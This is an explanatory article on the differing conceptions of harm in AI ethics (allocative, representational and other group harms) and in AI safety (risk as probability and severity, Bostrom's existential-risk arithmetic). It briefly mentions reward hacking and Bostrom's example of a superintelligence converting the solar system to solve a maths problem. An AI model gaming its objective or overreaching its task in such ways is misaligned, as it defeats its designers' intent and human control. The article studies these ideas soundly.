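# Rival conceptions of harm in AI ethics and AI safety

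## What do AI ethics and AI safety each mean by harm?

AI ethics and AI safety are two research fields that both aim to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the two names were synonyms until 2022, when he took leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) quotes Aaronson's discovery that the two communities "despise each other" and attributes the hostility mainly to competition for attention and money. A disagreement over what counts as harm underlies the hostility, and it affects which tests researchers run on AI systems and which laws they ask for.

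### The two fields

AI ethics is research and advocacy on fairness, accountability and justice in AI. It took shape in the late 2010s, when researchers began to document discrimination by systems already in use. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, names studies of face analysis, health care and web search as the starting point, and the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) as one of the venues that established the field institutionally. Computer scientists work in it alongside social scientists, humanities scholars and people from advocacy groups. Silva had a language model sort nearly 70,000 papers from ten conferences, all from 2020 to 2025, by title and abstract. Of the 4,226 papers it classified as ethics, 42% dealt with fairness and discrimination and 23% with privacy and surveillance. Misinformation, copyright and accountability each had a far smaller share.

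AI safety is research on preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control, with emphasis on severe outcomes from advanced systems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) begins the field's history with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines more intelligent than people as a threat to human survival. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues turned general concern about AI into an engineering agenda with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of their five problems was reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources, strongly influenced the field's direction. For years, though, engineering work remained somewhat separate from concern about extinction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential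 Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) opens by saying that its authors knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length.

AI safety research grew later. Silva counts 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of all papers the ten conferences accepted, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%, just ahead of the 1,213 ethics papers that year. The people who write safety papers work at AI companies, government institutes, nonprofits and universities.

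### Harm, hazard, risk and wrong

In this literature, "harm" most commonly means a setback to someone's interests, which leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. The wording comes from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) complain in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* that most articles on algorithmic harm don't define it, and that most of those that do borrow Feinberg's definition. Philosophers have rival accounts of harm, and the choice among them matters most when nobody can identify a victim.

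A hazard is a source or condition that could lead to harm. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. An unlocked medicine cabinet in a house with small children is a hazard, and a child being poisoned is a harm. The risk depends on how likely the children are to get into the cabinet and how dangerous its contents are. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes safety engineers as first identifying hazards, then analysing how likely each one is, then recommending ways to reduce the total risk.

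Researchers can study harm without estimating its probability. The bioethics encyclopedia entry *Harm* measures a harm by its kind, degree and duration, and leaves likelihood to risk assessment. A researcher who interviews people whose benefits a welfare algorithm has already cut off studies harm this way. Someone testing an unreleased model for dangerous abilities can observe only hazards, and must infer from them harms that nobody has suffered yet. AI ethics developed from evidence of actual harm and AI safety largely from evidence of hazards, which explains much of the two fields' suspicion of each other's evidence.

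To wrong someone is to treat them impermissibly, whether or not it leaves them worse off. Medicine has clear cases of harm without wrong. Doctors who must choose between patients in a disaster may let one come to harm and still act rightly. Surgeons also act rightly when they respect a competent patient's refusal of a life-saving operation. In an example from Diberardino and colleagues, software that calculates the best radiation dose for a cancer patient helps to damage the patient's body but wrongs nobody.

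Wrongs without harm are rarer. Diberardino and colleagues adapt a case from the ethicist John Banja in which a company's hiring algorithm rejects a qualified applicant because she belongs to a protected group. She dislikes the company, would have turned the job down, and happily takes one elsewhere. The rejection deprives her of nothing she wanted, but it still violates her rights.

The word "harm" implies wrongdoing more strongly in AI ethics than in AI safety. Most of the harms that AI ethics papers describe are also wrongs, as Diberardino and colleagues point out, and the papers seldom separate the two. Calling something a harm in that literature usually accuses someone of injustice, and so implies that a company or a regulator owes the victims something. But an earthquake can harm people without wronging them, and an AI safety researcher can estimate the deaths from a runaway system without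 first settling who would be to blame.

### The two conceptions

Researchers in AI ethics mainly use "harm" to mean an AI system denying resources to members of a social group, demeaning them or helping to keep them subordinate. AI safety researchers mainly mean the total loss that AI systems might cause, weighted by its probability, and they worry most about losses from which humanity could not recover.

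In AI ethics, *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) defines harms as "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's deployment and operation, and traces them to the interaction between technical components and social power. Under this definition, someone must experience the harm, and that person's place in society helps explain it. In AI safety, *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes to "individuals, environments, or institutions". That list omits social groups and power. It also omits extinction, although the paper later calls the field "survival-centric".

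Silva found a similar split in vocabulary. AI safety abstracts tend to name what the model does (attacks, outputs, jailbreaks), while AI ethics abstracts tend to name the people affected. About 78% of the ethics abstracts mention a harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 11% of the safety abstracts. The gap is real, but the measure favors ethics because it is based on that field's conception of harm. Silva's coding rules did not count a mention of catastrophic risk alone, or of generic "harmful content", as a mention of harm to people, so an abstract about preventing a disaster that would kill millions could be coded as not mentioning any.

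AI safety and AI ethics disagree about both facts and values. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, identify the factual disagreement: people in AI safety generally expect that autonomous systems beyond human control will become possible if the technology keeps developing, while people in AI ethics generally think the chance of this is negligible in the foreseeable future. Agreeing on these forecasts would not settle the disagreement about values. Safety research mostly expresses a utilitarian concern for the greatest number, including future generations, whereas ethics research gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

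### A chatbot that gives medical advice

An imaginary case isolates the dispute over values. A health service offers a chatbot that answers patients' questions about symptoms and medicines.

A researcher from AI ethics would want to know who gets worse advice. She might describe the same chest pain in two dialects, or as a man and then as a woman, and compare the replies. Shelby and colleagues call performance that varies with identity a quality-of-service harm. If the chatbot also steers some patients away from a specialist they need, it withholds a resource (an allocative harm), and if it portrays some patients as unreliable or prone to exaggerating their pain, it demeans them (a representational harm). She would also consider patients' circumstances. Diberardino and colleagues observe that a diagnostic system that gives no reasons may not harm most people, but a patient whom doctors have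 discriminated against before may find it so off-putting that they stop following treatment.

An AI safety researcher would ask how much injury to expect across all users, and then how bad the worst case could be. For example, a faulty update might give every user the same wrong dose on the same afternoon, or somebody might coax the chatbot into explaining how to make a poison.

In a hypothetical year, ten million patients use the chatbot, nine million in the majority language and one million in a minority language. The first version seriously injures 10 patients per million in both groups, or 100 people in all. A second version, trained on much more text in the majority language, injures 5 per million in the majority group and 40 per million in the minority group. That is 45 people in the majority and 40 in the minority, or 85 in all.

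The second version injures 15 fewer people in total, but the way it distributes injuries looks very unfair. Minority patients are now injured at eight times the majority's rate, and 30 more of them are injured than under the first version, while all the benefit goes to others. Few people in either field would ignore either figure, but the two fields would weigh them differently. Better forecasts would not settle this disagreement, because it doesn't depend on rogue machines or on how fast the technology advances.

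The case also shows that harm and wrong can occur separately. A patient who follows advice in line with the best clinical evidence and suffers a rare reaction has been harmed, though no one has wronged him. A minority-language patient who gets a careless answer, distrusts it and sees a doctor instead is unhurt but may still have a grievance. The question is harder if these patients had no source of medical advice before the chatbot, because even the second version may then leave them better off than having no chatbot. Feinberg's formula needs a baseline, and either having no chatbot or having the first version is a natural choice. The patients are plainly harmed compared with having the first version. If the baseline is no chatbot, they suffer no harm on balance, and their complaint has to be that the health service treated them unjustly when it chose the second version.

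### Why the division is a simplification

The two camps are simplified types that actual researchers fit poorly. The division between them became more entrenched in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Critics replied that the letter focused on speculative risks and overlooked harms the industry was already causing. Bristow and colleagues describe the resulting stereotypes in order to challenge them. They find considerable common ground between the camps, including support for regulation and doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities seriously.

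They also object to the labels "near-term" and "long-term", because discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future and loss of control could do serious damage within a decade. Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, wants to drop the labels for the second reason. He also doubts that attention to one field takes attention and resources from the other. He cites two early studies, though he considers neither conclusive. One found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in the months after the letter. The other found that people who had read about safety concerns became more willing to support work on ethics problems.

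The overlap between the two fields depends on how one measures it. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Yet they classed 51% of authors with at least two papers as "mixed". An author counts as mixed if their papers match keywords from both a safety list and an ethics list, so a single paper on a borderline topic could be enough. Only 9.5% of papers were mixed. Researchers apparently move between the topics fairly often but less often combine them in one paper.

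AI ethics has a formal wing and a critical wing. Formal researchers write statistical definitions of fairness and test systems against them. Critical researchers, who draw on social theory and studies of how technologies get made, ask who holds power over a system and whether anyone should build it. The formal wing dominates at the conferences Silva surveyed, where 68.5% of ethics papers rely on automated metrics and under 5% are mainly about participation and power. The survey leaves out books and journal articles, which critical scholars also publish. Silva writes from the critical side and criticizes both fields, arguing that work on fairness has often fallen into "traps" because researchers misunderstood how discrimination operates in society, and that the scope of AI safety determines "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias".

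Many people who work on AI safety reject framing the field around existential risks such as extinction, according to *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025). The paper treats the field as a continuation of ordinary safety engineering, such as aviation safety. It reviews 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, from a search that ended in November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, and the next largest with a lack of monitoring. The smallest of its eight categories was the one that includes corrigibility, or whether an AI agent would let people correct it. The search favoured these results because it included the term "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", and left out the online forums where much of the discussion of extinction takes place.

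Silva's count is a useful check because it includes only research on highly capable systems and classes general robustness work separately. Even in this narrower set, only 28 of 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) are mainly about control, deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most of the rest are about how models work internally, how to find their weaknesses by attacking them, or how to train them to behave well. Fear of catastrophe may well motivate this work, but catastrophe is seldom its subject.

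Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish three ideas of AI safety among researchers: the prevention of any harm from AI, the prevention of catastrophe from future systems, and a branch of safety engineering. They defend the first, which makes research on bias and privacy as much a part of AI safety as research on systems that escape human control. Their definition still leaves out some of AI ethics, because in their view questions about who may legitimately exercise power through AI, or what explanation a person is owed after an automated decision, are often not about reducing harm.

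## Why does AI ethics look for harm in how groups are treated and portrayed?

AI ethics took its idea of harm from two older bodies of thought. Discrimination lawyers had long asked whether a rule leaves some groups with fewer jobs, homes or loans. Scholars of race, gender and technology had asked how words and images keep some groups below others. In 2017 four researchers named the first concern allocative harm and the second representational harm, and these have been the field's main terms for harm ever since.

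### The legal root and the critical root

American anti-discrimination law lists protected characteristics, such as race, sex and religion, and forbids employers to disadvantage people because of them. It also recognises disparate impact, where a rule that mentions no protected characteristic still excludes one group much more often than another without sufficient justification. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case that established the doctrine, a power company required diplomas and aptitude tests for its better-paid jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black workers than white workers, and the company could not show that they were closely related to job performance. The Supreme Court ruled against the company without finding that it had meant to discriminate.

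The doctrine of disparate impact doesn't depend on intent, so it suits software, which has none. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst applied it to machine learning in "Big Data's Disparate Impact" (2016). In her entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Abeba Birhane credits them with a systematic analysis of how design decisions, definitions of data and proxy variables build discrimination into a system. A proxy is a variable that stands in for another. If a lender deletes race from its records but keeps postcodes, the postcodes still reveal much the same thing in a segregated city. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, calls such overlaps "redundant encodings". He points out that it isn't obvious how strong a correlation must be before a variable becomes worrying, or how relevant the variable must be to justify using it anyway.

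AI ethics took from this legal tradition the habit of comparing outcomes between groups and disregarding motive. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, from the developers of the fairness assessment toolkit Fairlearn, judges whether a system is unfair by its impact on people, regardless of cause or intent. But disparate impact doctrine mainly covers decisions about things like jobs, housing and credit. It is little help when a search engine returns insulting pictures of a group, because nobody has lost a job or a loan.

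Critical scholars have argued that a stereotype does harm by helping to hold a whole group down, and that it can do so even if no member of the group ever sees it. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins wrote about "controlling images", stereotypes of Black women in literature, news and television that make their subordination look natural or deserved. In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), Safiya Noble extended this analysis to search engines and showed that they often reproduce racism and sexism.

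The two roots differ on who can be a victim. Anti-discrimination law protects people of every race and both sexes, so a white applicant or a man can bring a claim. Under the subordination view, only members of subordinated groups can be victims. Current definitions of allocative harm differ in the same way. Shelby and colleagues describe it as withholding resources from historically marginalized groups, while other researchers apply the term to unfair allocation between any social groups.

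### The distinction of 2017

Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach presented "The Problem with Bias" at a conference on the history of computing in 2017. Later that year Crawford, then at Microsoft, presented the distinction between allocative and representational harms in a keynote at NIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Gizmodo quoted her as saying that an allocative harm occurs when a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource". Representational harms occur when systems "reinforce the subordination of some groups along the lines of identity", whether or not anyone loses a resource.

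The first definition is too broad, since it also covers a bank that refuses a loan to somebody who could never repay it. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) restates the 2017 paper's version in nearly the same terms, as the withholding of opportunities or resources from certain people or groups. Later writers usually add the word "unfairly", so identifying an allocative harm requires first deciding what a fair allocation would be.

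Crawford described harms of allocation as immediate, discrete, transactional and easy to quantify, and harms of representation as long-term, diffuse, cultural and difficult to formalize. The online explainer *bias i* reproduces Crawford's table of these differences.

Amazon's experimental recruiting software is often cited as an example of allocative harm. Reuters reported in 2018 that the software had been trained on résumés from mostly male applicants and had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", such as those naming a women's club. A lower score for the same qualifications is easy to observe and count. But Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. If that is true, Reuters documented a hazard that would have caused harm had the company relied on the scores.

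Crawford illustrated representational harm with a 2013 study by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney. Sweeney searched the web for people's names and recorded the ads that appeared beside the results. The word "arrest" appeared in a greater share of the ads for first names common among Black people than for those common among white people. No single ad did measurable damage, but together they associated being Black with being a criminal.

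Sweeney also thought that an employer who looked up an applicant might see the advertisement and decide against hiring, in which case the representational harm would cause an allocative one. According to *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018), Crawford argued that representational harm lies at the root of every form of allocative harm. This seems too strong, because a system can also treat a group unfairly when its training data contained too few examples of them, as the Fairlearn developers note. A medical model might fail patients with a rare blood type for that reason, even if nobody holds a stereotype about them.

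The table also makes the contrast between discrete and diffuse harms look sharper than it is. *Harm, Discrimination, and Measurement*, a course chapter on fairness, points out that unfair decisions affect people beyond those directly involved, and that the effects of those decisions depend on the surrounding institutions. A refused mortgage, for example, is a single event, but it may also determine which school the applicant's children attend.

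### What researchers on language technology were studying

Research on language technology counted representational harms first, even if allocative harms are easier to count. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) collected every paper they could find on social bias in systems that process written text, 146 in total. They used the 2017 distinction to sort the papers twice, first by the harm each paper gave as its reason for the work, and then by the harm its technique was meant to measure or reduce. One paper could fall into several categories.

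| Category | Papers giving it as a motivation | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations between a system's behavior and a group's language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

Another 20 papers were surveys or general frameworks. The mismatch in the first row comes from what the papers studied. The most common object of study, in 54 papers, was the word embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word by the contexts in which it appears. Embeddings may place "programmer" closer to "man" than to "woman", but allocation happens later, in a product that somebody else builds, and the researcher usually has no access to the product's decisions. About 16% of the papers named a representational harm such as stereotyping alongside a more distant allocative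 harm, often the unfair filtering of résumés. Many of them used the imagined allocative harm to justify the work without measuring it.

Blodgett and colleagues' deeper complaint was that researchers seldom explained why the behavior they called bias was harmful, or to whom. In their review, 32% of papers gave no apparent moral reason, often focusing only on a system's performance. Researchers used "racial bias" to describe both embeddings that placed African American names near unpleasant words and toxicity filters that rated tweets in African American English as more offensive. The first is prejudice expressed in text, while the second disadvantages people who write in that dialect, so correcting one would not by itself correct the other.

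They recommended that researchers treat representational harms as harmful in their own right, not only when they lead to losses such as a lost job. Their reasons came from the study of language. Beliefs about which ways of speaking are correct readily become beliefs about the speakers, and in the United States, portraying non-white people's speech as deficient has long helped to justify racial hierarchy. A toxicity filter that penalizes a dialect continues this pattern even if it removes no tweets.

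### Five types of harm

The two categories from 2017 soon proved too few. Shelby and colleagues reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, most of which described more than one type of harm, and sorted the harms into five types. The first two are the original categories, divided more finely.

Representational harms include stereotyping, demeaning and erasing social groups. They also include denying people the chance to say who they are, treating social categories as facts of nature, and alienating people by ignoring the relevance of their group membership. Software that infers gender from the shape of a face can both deny people the chance to state their gender and treat gender as a fact of nature. Allocative harms are losses of opportunity or money. People lose opportunities when advertisers hide housing from people of some races. Video creators may lose advertising income because of how a platform's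 software treats words in a title, and these losses fall disproportionately on queer and transgender creators and on creators of color.

The third type, quality-of-service harm, occurs in speech recognition, where one study found about 35 errors per hundred words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. People lose a useful service, and they do extra work as they learn to change how they speak until the software transcribes them correctly. Some also described feeling that the technology was not meant for them. Blodgett and colleagues had classed differences in performance as representational harms, so the same result can count as either type, depending on the scheme.

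Interpersonal harms arise when technology damages relations between people or weakens someone's control over their own life. They include privacy violations, damage to health, loss of agency and violence that technology makes easier. In one case from the literature, a woman had left a controlling partner. Her car's air conditioning kept turning off, and she later found that he was still connected to the car through its app. In another case, an app kept showing advertisements for maternity clothes to a woman who had miscarried, and she had no way to tell it to stop.

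The fifth type, social-system harm, covers damage to knowledge, culture, politics, the economy and the environment. These harms build up over many uses of many systems, often without a single identifiable incident. They include disinformation, the erosion of civil liberties and sudden market crashes caused by trading algorithms.

The last two types fit less easily with the idea that harm is a matter of how groups are treated, because anyone can be stalked and a market crash can ruin people of every background. Shelby and colleagues keep both within the conception by stressing that existing inequalities shape who suffers and how badly. Their taxonomy does not rank the types, so it lists a demeaning image label alongside a market crash without comparing the size of the two harms.

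Their search terms included "allocative harm" and "representational harm", which made them more likely to find continuity with 2017. They acknowledge that the academic literature they reviewed reflects mainly Western views and leaves out much of what community campaigners have said about harm.

### What makes a representation harmful?

In one conversation, a user asks ChatGPT to name some famous soccer stars, and it lists Lionel Messi, Cristiano Ronaldo, Neymar and other men. Researchers disagree about whether the list itself is a representational harm or whether harm begins only when the list changes how somebody thinks or acts.

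Many researchers locate the harm in the output. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) describes interviews with people who test language models. The interviewers had examples for anyone who didn't know the term "representational harm". In one, a user asks for talented soccer players and the model lists only male athletes. The interviewers presented this as erasure and didn't mention any effect on the user.

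The soccer conversation comes from *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* by Chien and Danks (2024), who think the harm lies in the user's mind. They surveyed existing definitions and called most of them "behaviorist" because they pointed to observable behavior, such as derogatory language, discrimination or violence. They think such behavior is evidence of a representational harm, not the harm itself. They define the harm as a change in how someone thinks or feels about a group or themselves that could leave an individual worse off. A girl who reads the list might conclude that women don't get recognition in soccer and lose interest in playing. Another girl might train harder but feel more stressed.

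There are two main arguments against judging harm from a system's output alone. The first is that an association between a group and something negative does not show that the system has caused anything, since it may only reflect an existing inequality. The second is that some negative associations may be acceptable. A model that rates less-educated people as less creditworthy might describe the economy accurately and help a government decide where to offer support. Removing the association could even harm these people by getting them loans that they cannot manage without help.

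Their definition also covers a harm that the allocative category leaves out. Suppose an algorithm labels a woman a credit risk but the bank lends to her anyway. She has suffered no allocative harm because she got the loan, but if the label was mistaken and she thinks less of herself because of it, she has suffered a representational harm.

A drawback of this definition is that a slur does no representational harm, however vile it is, if it changes nobody's beliefs or feelings. One could reply that the slur still wrongs the people it insults. Researchers who follow Collins would not find that reply sufficient, because they think a demeaning image supports a hierarchy whether or not one can trace its effect on a given reader.

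It is also very hard to apply. Chien and Danks suggest using established psychological questionnaires, such as a four-question scale of perceived competence, before and after a conversation. They concede that constant surveys would annoy users and bias their answers, and that linking a conversation to someone's later anxiety could take years or decades of follow-up. They expect that researchers will often have to rely on behavior instead, as an indirect sign of what people think.

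### An example in terms of speech acts

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, try to settle the dispute by separating what a system does from what happens as a result. They borrow from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who argued that people do things by speaking. Someone who asks "Can you pass the salt?" utters certain words (the locution) and, by saying them, makes a request (the illocution). If a listener then passes the salt, that is a perlocutionary effect of the request. Corvi and colleagues treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as illocutions, and representational harms as their perlocutionary effects.

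Imagine that a recruiter is considering an applicant aged 61 and asks a chatbot for advice. Three replies would each do something different:

- "Older workers are loyal, but they don't pick up new software" is stereotyping. It makes older workers alike and unlike everyone else, and it treats slowness with software as part of what being an older worker means. The compliment doesn't change this, since a stereotype can be flattering or neutral.
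- "Nobody enjoys having older people on their team" is demeaning. It too sets the group apart, this time as unlikable, but it doesn't suggest that an older person must have some trait to count as a typical one.
- "Age discrimination was never a real problem" is erasing. It denies a difference that matters, because it presents older and younger applicants as if they had faced the same treatment.

The effects of these replies are a separate matter. The applicant may feel humiliated on learning what the chatbot wrote, and the recruiter may come to think less of older people. If the recruiter rejects her for that reason, she also suffers an allocative harm. Corvi and colleagues say that Chien and Danks's definition deals entirely with effects of this kind, and so complements their own list of system behaviors. Separating behaviors from effects is useful in practice because a tester can look for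 the three kinds of reply in a model's output, but has to study people over time to find out whether they withdraw from public debate, an effect that an earlier taxonomy had listed alongside stereotyping.

Corvi and colleagues hold that a representational harm occurs when an output helps to entrench a harmful social hierarchy. On their view, this happens as soon as the system produces the output, even if no reader changes her mind. So although they call the harm an effect, in practice a tester who finds a demeaning sentence has also found the harm. They assume in their definition that one more such sentence strengthens a hierarchy, but whether it does is an empirical question.

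The taxonomy also applies to single sentences, not yet to patterns across many outputs. No sentence in the soccer list is false or insulting, and one list of three male players might be innocent, but it would be harder to excuse a thousand such lists that never included a woman.

### What practitioners say

People who test language models professionally find many of the published tools for measuring these harms unusable. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 of these practitioners in summer 2024, half of them from large technology companies. All 12 had problems that kept them from using public tests and datasets, and no more than two of them used any one tool. Harvey and colleagues recruited partly through their own networks and had a low response rate, so the interviews are better evidence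 of what kinds of problems exist than of how common they are.

Some interviewees questioned whether a tool measured the right thing. One found that many examples in a dataset for finding gender bias in hate-speech detectors merely contained words about gender. Another said that testers could only hope the racial stereotypes in a general dataset would turn up in the specific system they were testing. A third had to develop new tests suited to situations at work. Half were uneasy about any public test, because the answers may have been in a model's training data. Even a sound test produces a number without showing at what point it becomes a problem.

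Representational harm is hard to measure partly because of the concept itself. In *Gaps Between Research and Practice*, nine of the 12 said that measuring representational harms required more and different information than measuring other harms, such as privacy violations. Six mentioned context, since the same remark can be harmless in one culture and demeaning in another. Katzman and colleagues (2023) had found a related problem in software that labels photographs. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, they identified four kinds of representational harm, but the five existing approaches to measuring fairness did not match up one to one with them.

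The complaints matter beyond these companies, because most of the ethics papers in Silva's 2026 survey relied on automated metrics. They also affect which harms testers look for. Some testers gave low priority to harms they had no clear way to fix. Two saw less commercial reason to measure representational harms than, for instance, poor quality of service. Some had colleagues who thought it pointless to check for demeaning content, because well-trained models rarely produce it outright. That may be true of slurs, but it is no reason to skip checking for erasure, which can occur even in a polite and accurate list of soccer players.

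## Why does AI safety count harm as probability times magnitude?

AI safety's way of counting harm has two origins, which people often conflate. The definition of risk as likelihood and severity combined comes from safety engineering. Decision theorists, who study rational choice under uncertainty, add a rule for choosing between options. They multiply each possible loss by its probability, add up the results and recommend the option with the lowest total. An engineer can accept the definition without following that rule. The best-known arguments about human extinction also depend on the ethical view that losses to different people simply add up, including losses to people who have not been born.

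### Risk in safety engineering

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, wanted a definition that would hold up in public disputes over things like nuclear power. They proposed that a risk analyst should ask what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answers form triplets of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets. The analyst can order the scenarios from mildest to worst and draw a curve that shows, for each amount of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much.

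Kaplan and Garrick rejected the popular formula "risk is probability times consequence" as misleading, because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent mishap. They treated risk as the whole curve, and the average as only one fact about it. The second version of the imaginary health chatbot injured 85 patients in a year. Suppose a third version normally injures nobody but has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a fault that injures 85,000. Both versions average 85 injuries a year, but a health minister could reasonably refuse to treat them alike.

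Under the engineering concept of risk, analysts can record different kinds of damage separately, such as deaths and lost property. They could record injuries to majority-language and minority-language patients separately in the same way, so the concept doesn't require them to add all the victims together.

Kaplan and Garrick used "probability" to mean a degree of belief, which let them discuss events that had never happened. Risk in this sense depends on what the observer knows. They mention a man in Los Angeles who would have called it perfectly safe to reach into his mailbox, because he didn't know somebody had put a rattlesnake in it. They added a category called "other" for dangers nobody had thought of, and gave it a probability too.

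International standards use a similar definition. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), also known as Guide 51, advises people who draft standards on the safety of people, property and the environment. It defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity, which need not be their product. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to AI.

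### Expected loss

Multiplication comes from decision theory. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a proposal for monitoring AI systems after release, define AI risk as expected loss:

**Expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ**

Each numbered term stands for one possible outcome within a chosen period. The outcomes must not overlap, and together must cover everything that could happen, including the outcome in which nobody gets hurt. An outcome's probability is p, and the probabilities add up to 1. The size of its harm is L, measured in a common unit such as deaths or dollars. Banerjee and Raju point out that the probabilities depend on where and how people use a system, so a model considered in isolation has no fixed risk.

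Much of the moral judgement goes into choosing L. If every injury counts as 1, the first version of the chatbot scores 100 and the second scores 85, so minimizing expected loss favours the second. But an analyst might count an injury to a minority-language patient double because these patients are already worse served. The first version then scores 110 and the second 125, which reverses the choice. The formula can therefore account for how harm falls on groups, but only if someone builds that concern into L. It is less useful for wrongs that leave nobody worse off, such as a biased algorithm rejecting an applicant for a job she didn't want, because the loss is zero.

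Touzet and colleagues looked at five established industries (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) and found that all of them combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. These industries therefore don't simply minimize expected harm, because they don't trade the events they rule out against smaller, likelier harms.

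### Bostrom's grid

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the language of risk to human survival. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he describes a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. He sorts examples into a six-cell grid of scope and intensity.

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
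| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half covers disasters that leave survivors, such as a collapse from which civilization never recovers. A world war or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would count as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom adds that such an event would still be horrible and could be terminal for the groups it persecuted.

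The grid shows how far this approach is from AI ethics. Genocide is the gravest thing one group can do to another, yet it sits one row above the bottom because most of humanity would survive it. Bostrom writes that the worst disasters of the past, though tragic for the people they struck, are "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. A scholar who studies how societies oppress groups would probably object that nobody experiences harm from that perspective.

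Bostrom's probabilities are degrees of belief, like Kaplan and Garrick's. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it couldn't have, but Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could rule the danger out at the time. He also argues that humanity cannot learn to handle such risks by trial and error, because it couldn't recover from the first error. This is why AI safety researchers are willing to act on evidence of hazards alone. One of Bostrom's examples of an existential risk is a superintelligent machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator to do it.

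### The value of a hundred-millionth

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quantifies the loss from an existential catastrophe. It starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war, but Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because only the second would end a civilization that might otherwise last for a billion years.

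The calculation takes four steps:

1. The Earth stays habitable for another billion years, and a billion people can live on it at any one time. That makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of human life.
2. If a life lasts about a century, this is enough for 10¹⁶ lives.
3. Some project reduces the probability of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point, which is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸.
4. The project is worth 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives in expectation, or a hundred million.

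This is Bostrom's cautious version. If people settle space and minds can run on computers, he puts the potential at 10⁵² lives or more. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, he writes, a reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10²⁰ lives. (His own inputs actually give 10³⁰, but by this stage ten extra zeros make no difference to the argument.)

Bostrom explicitly assumes that lives usually have positive value and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place, or on whether the person already exists or would exist only if humanity survives. The project's value depends heavily on counting people who don't yet exist. If only the roughly eight billion people now alive counted, and the catastrophe killed them all, it would be worth about 80 lives.

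The calculation also assumes that humanity, once past this danger, would go on to fill the billion years. Thorstad's blog series *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* argues that estimates like Bostrom's are inflated, and they are very sensitive to this assumption. If humanity faces a 1% chance of extinction in every century, for ever, it can expect to last about a hundred more centuries. At a billion lives per century, that comes to 10¹¹ lives, and the project is worth a thousand of them. It may still be an excellent use of money, but its expected value is no longer far greater than that of every alternative.

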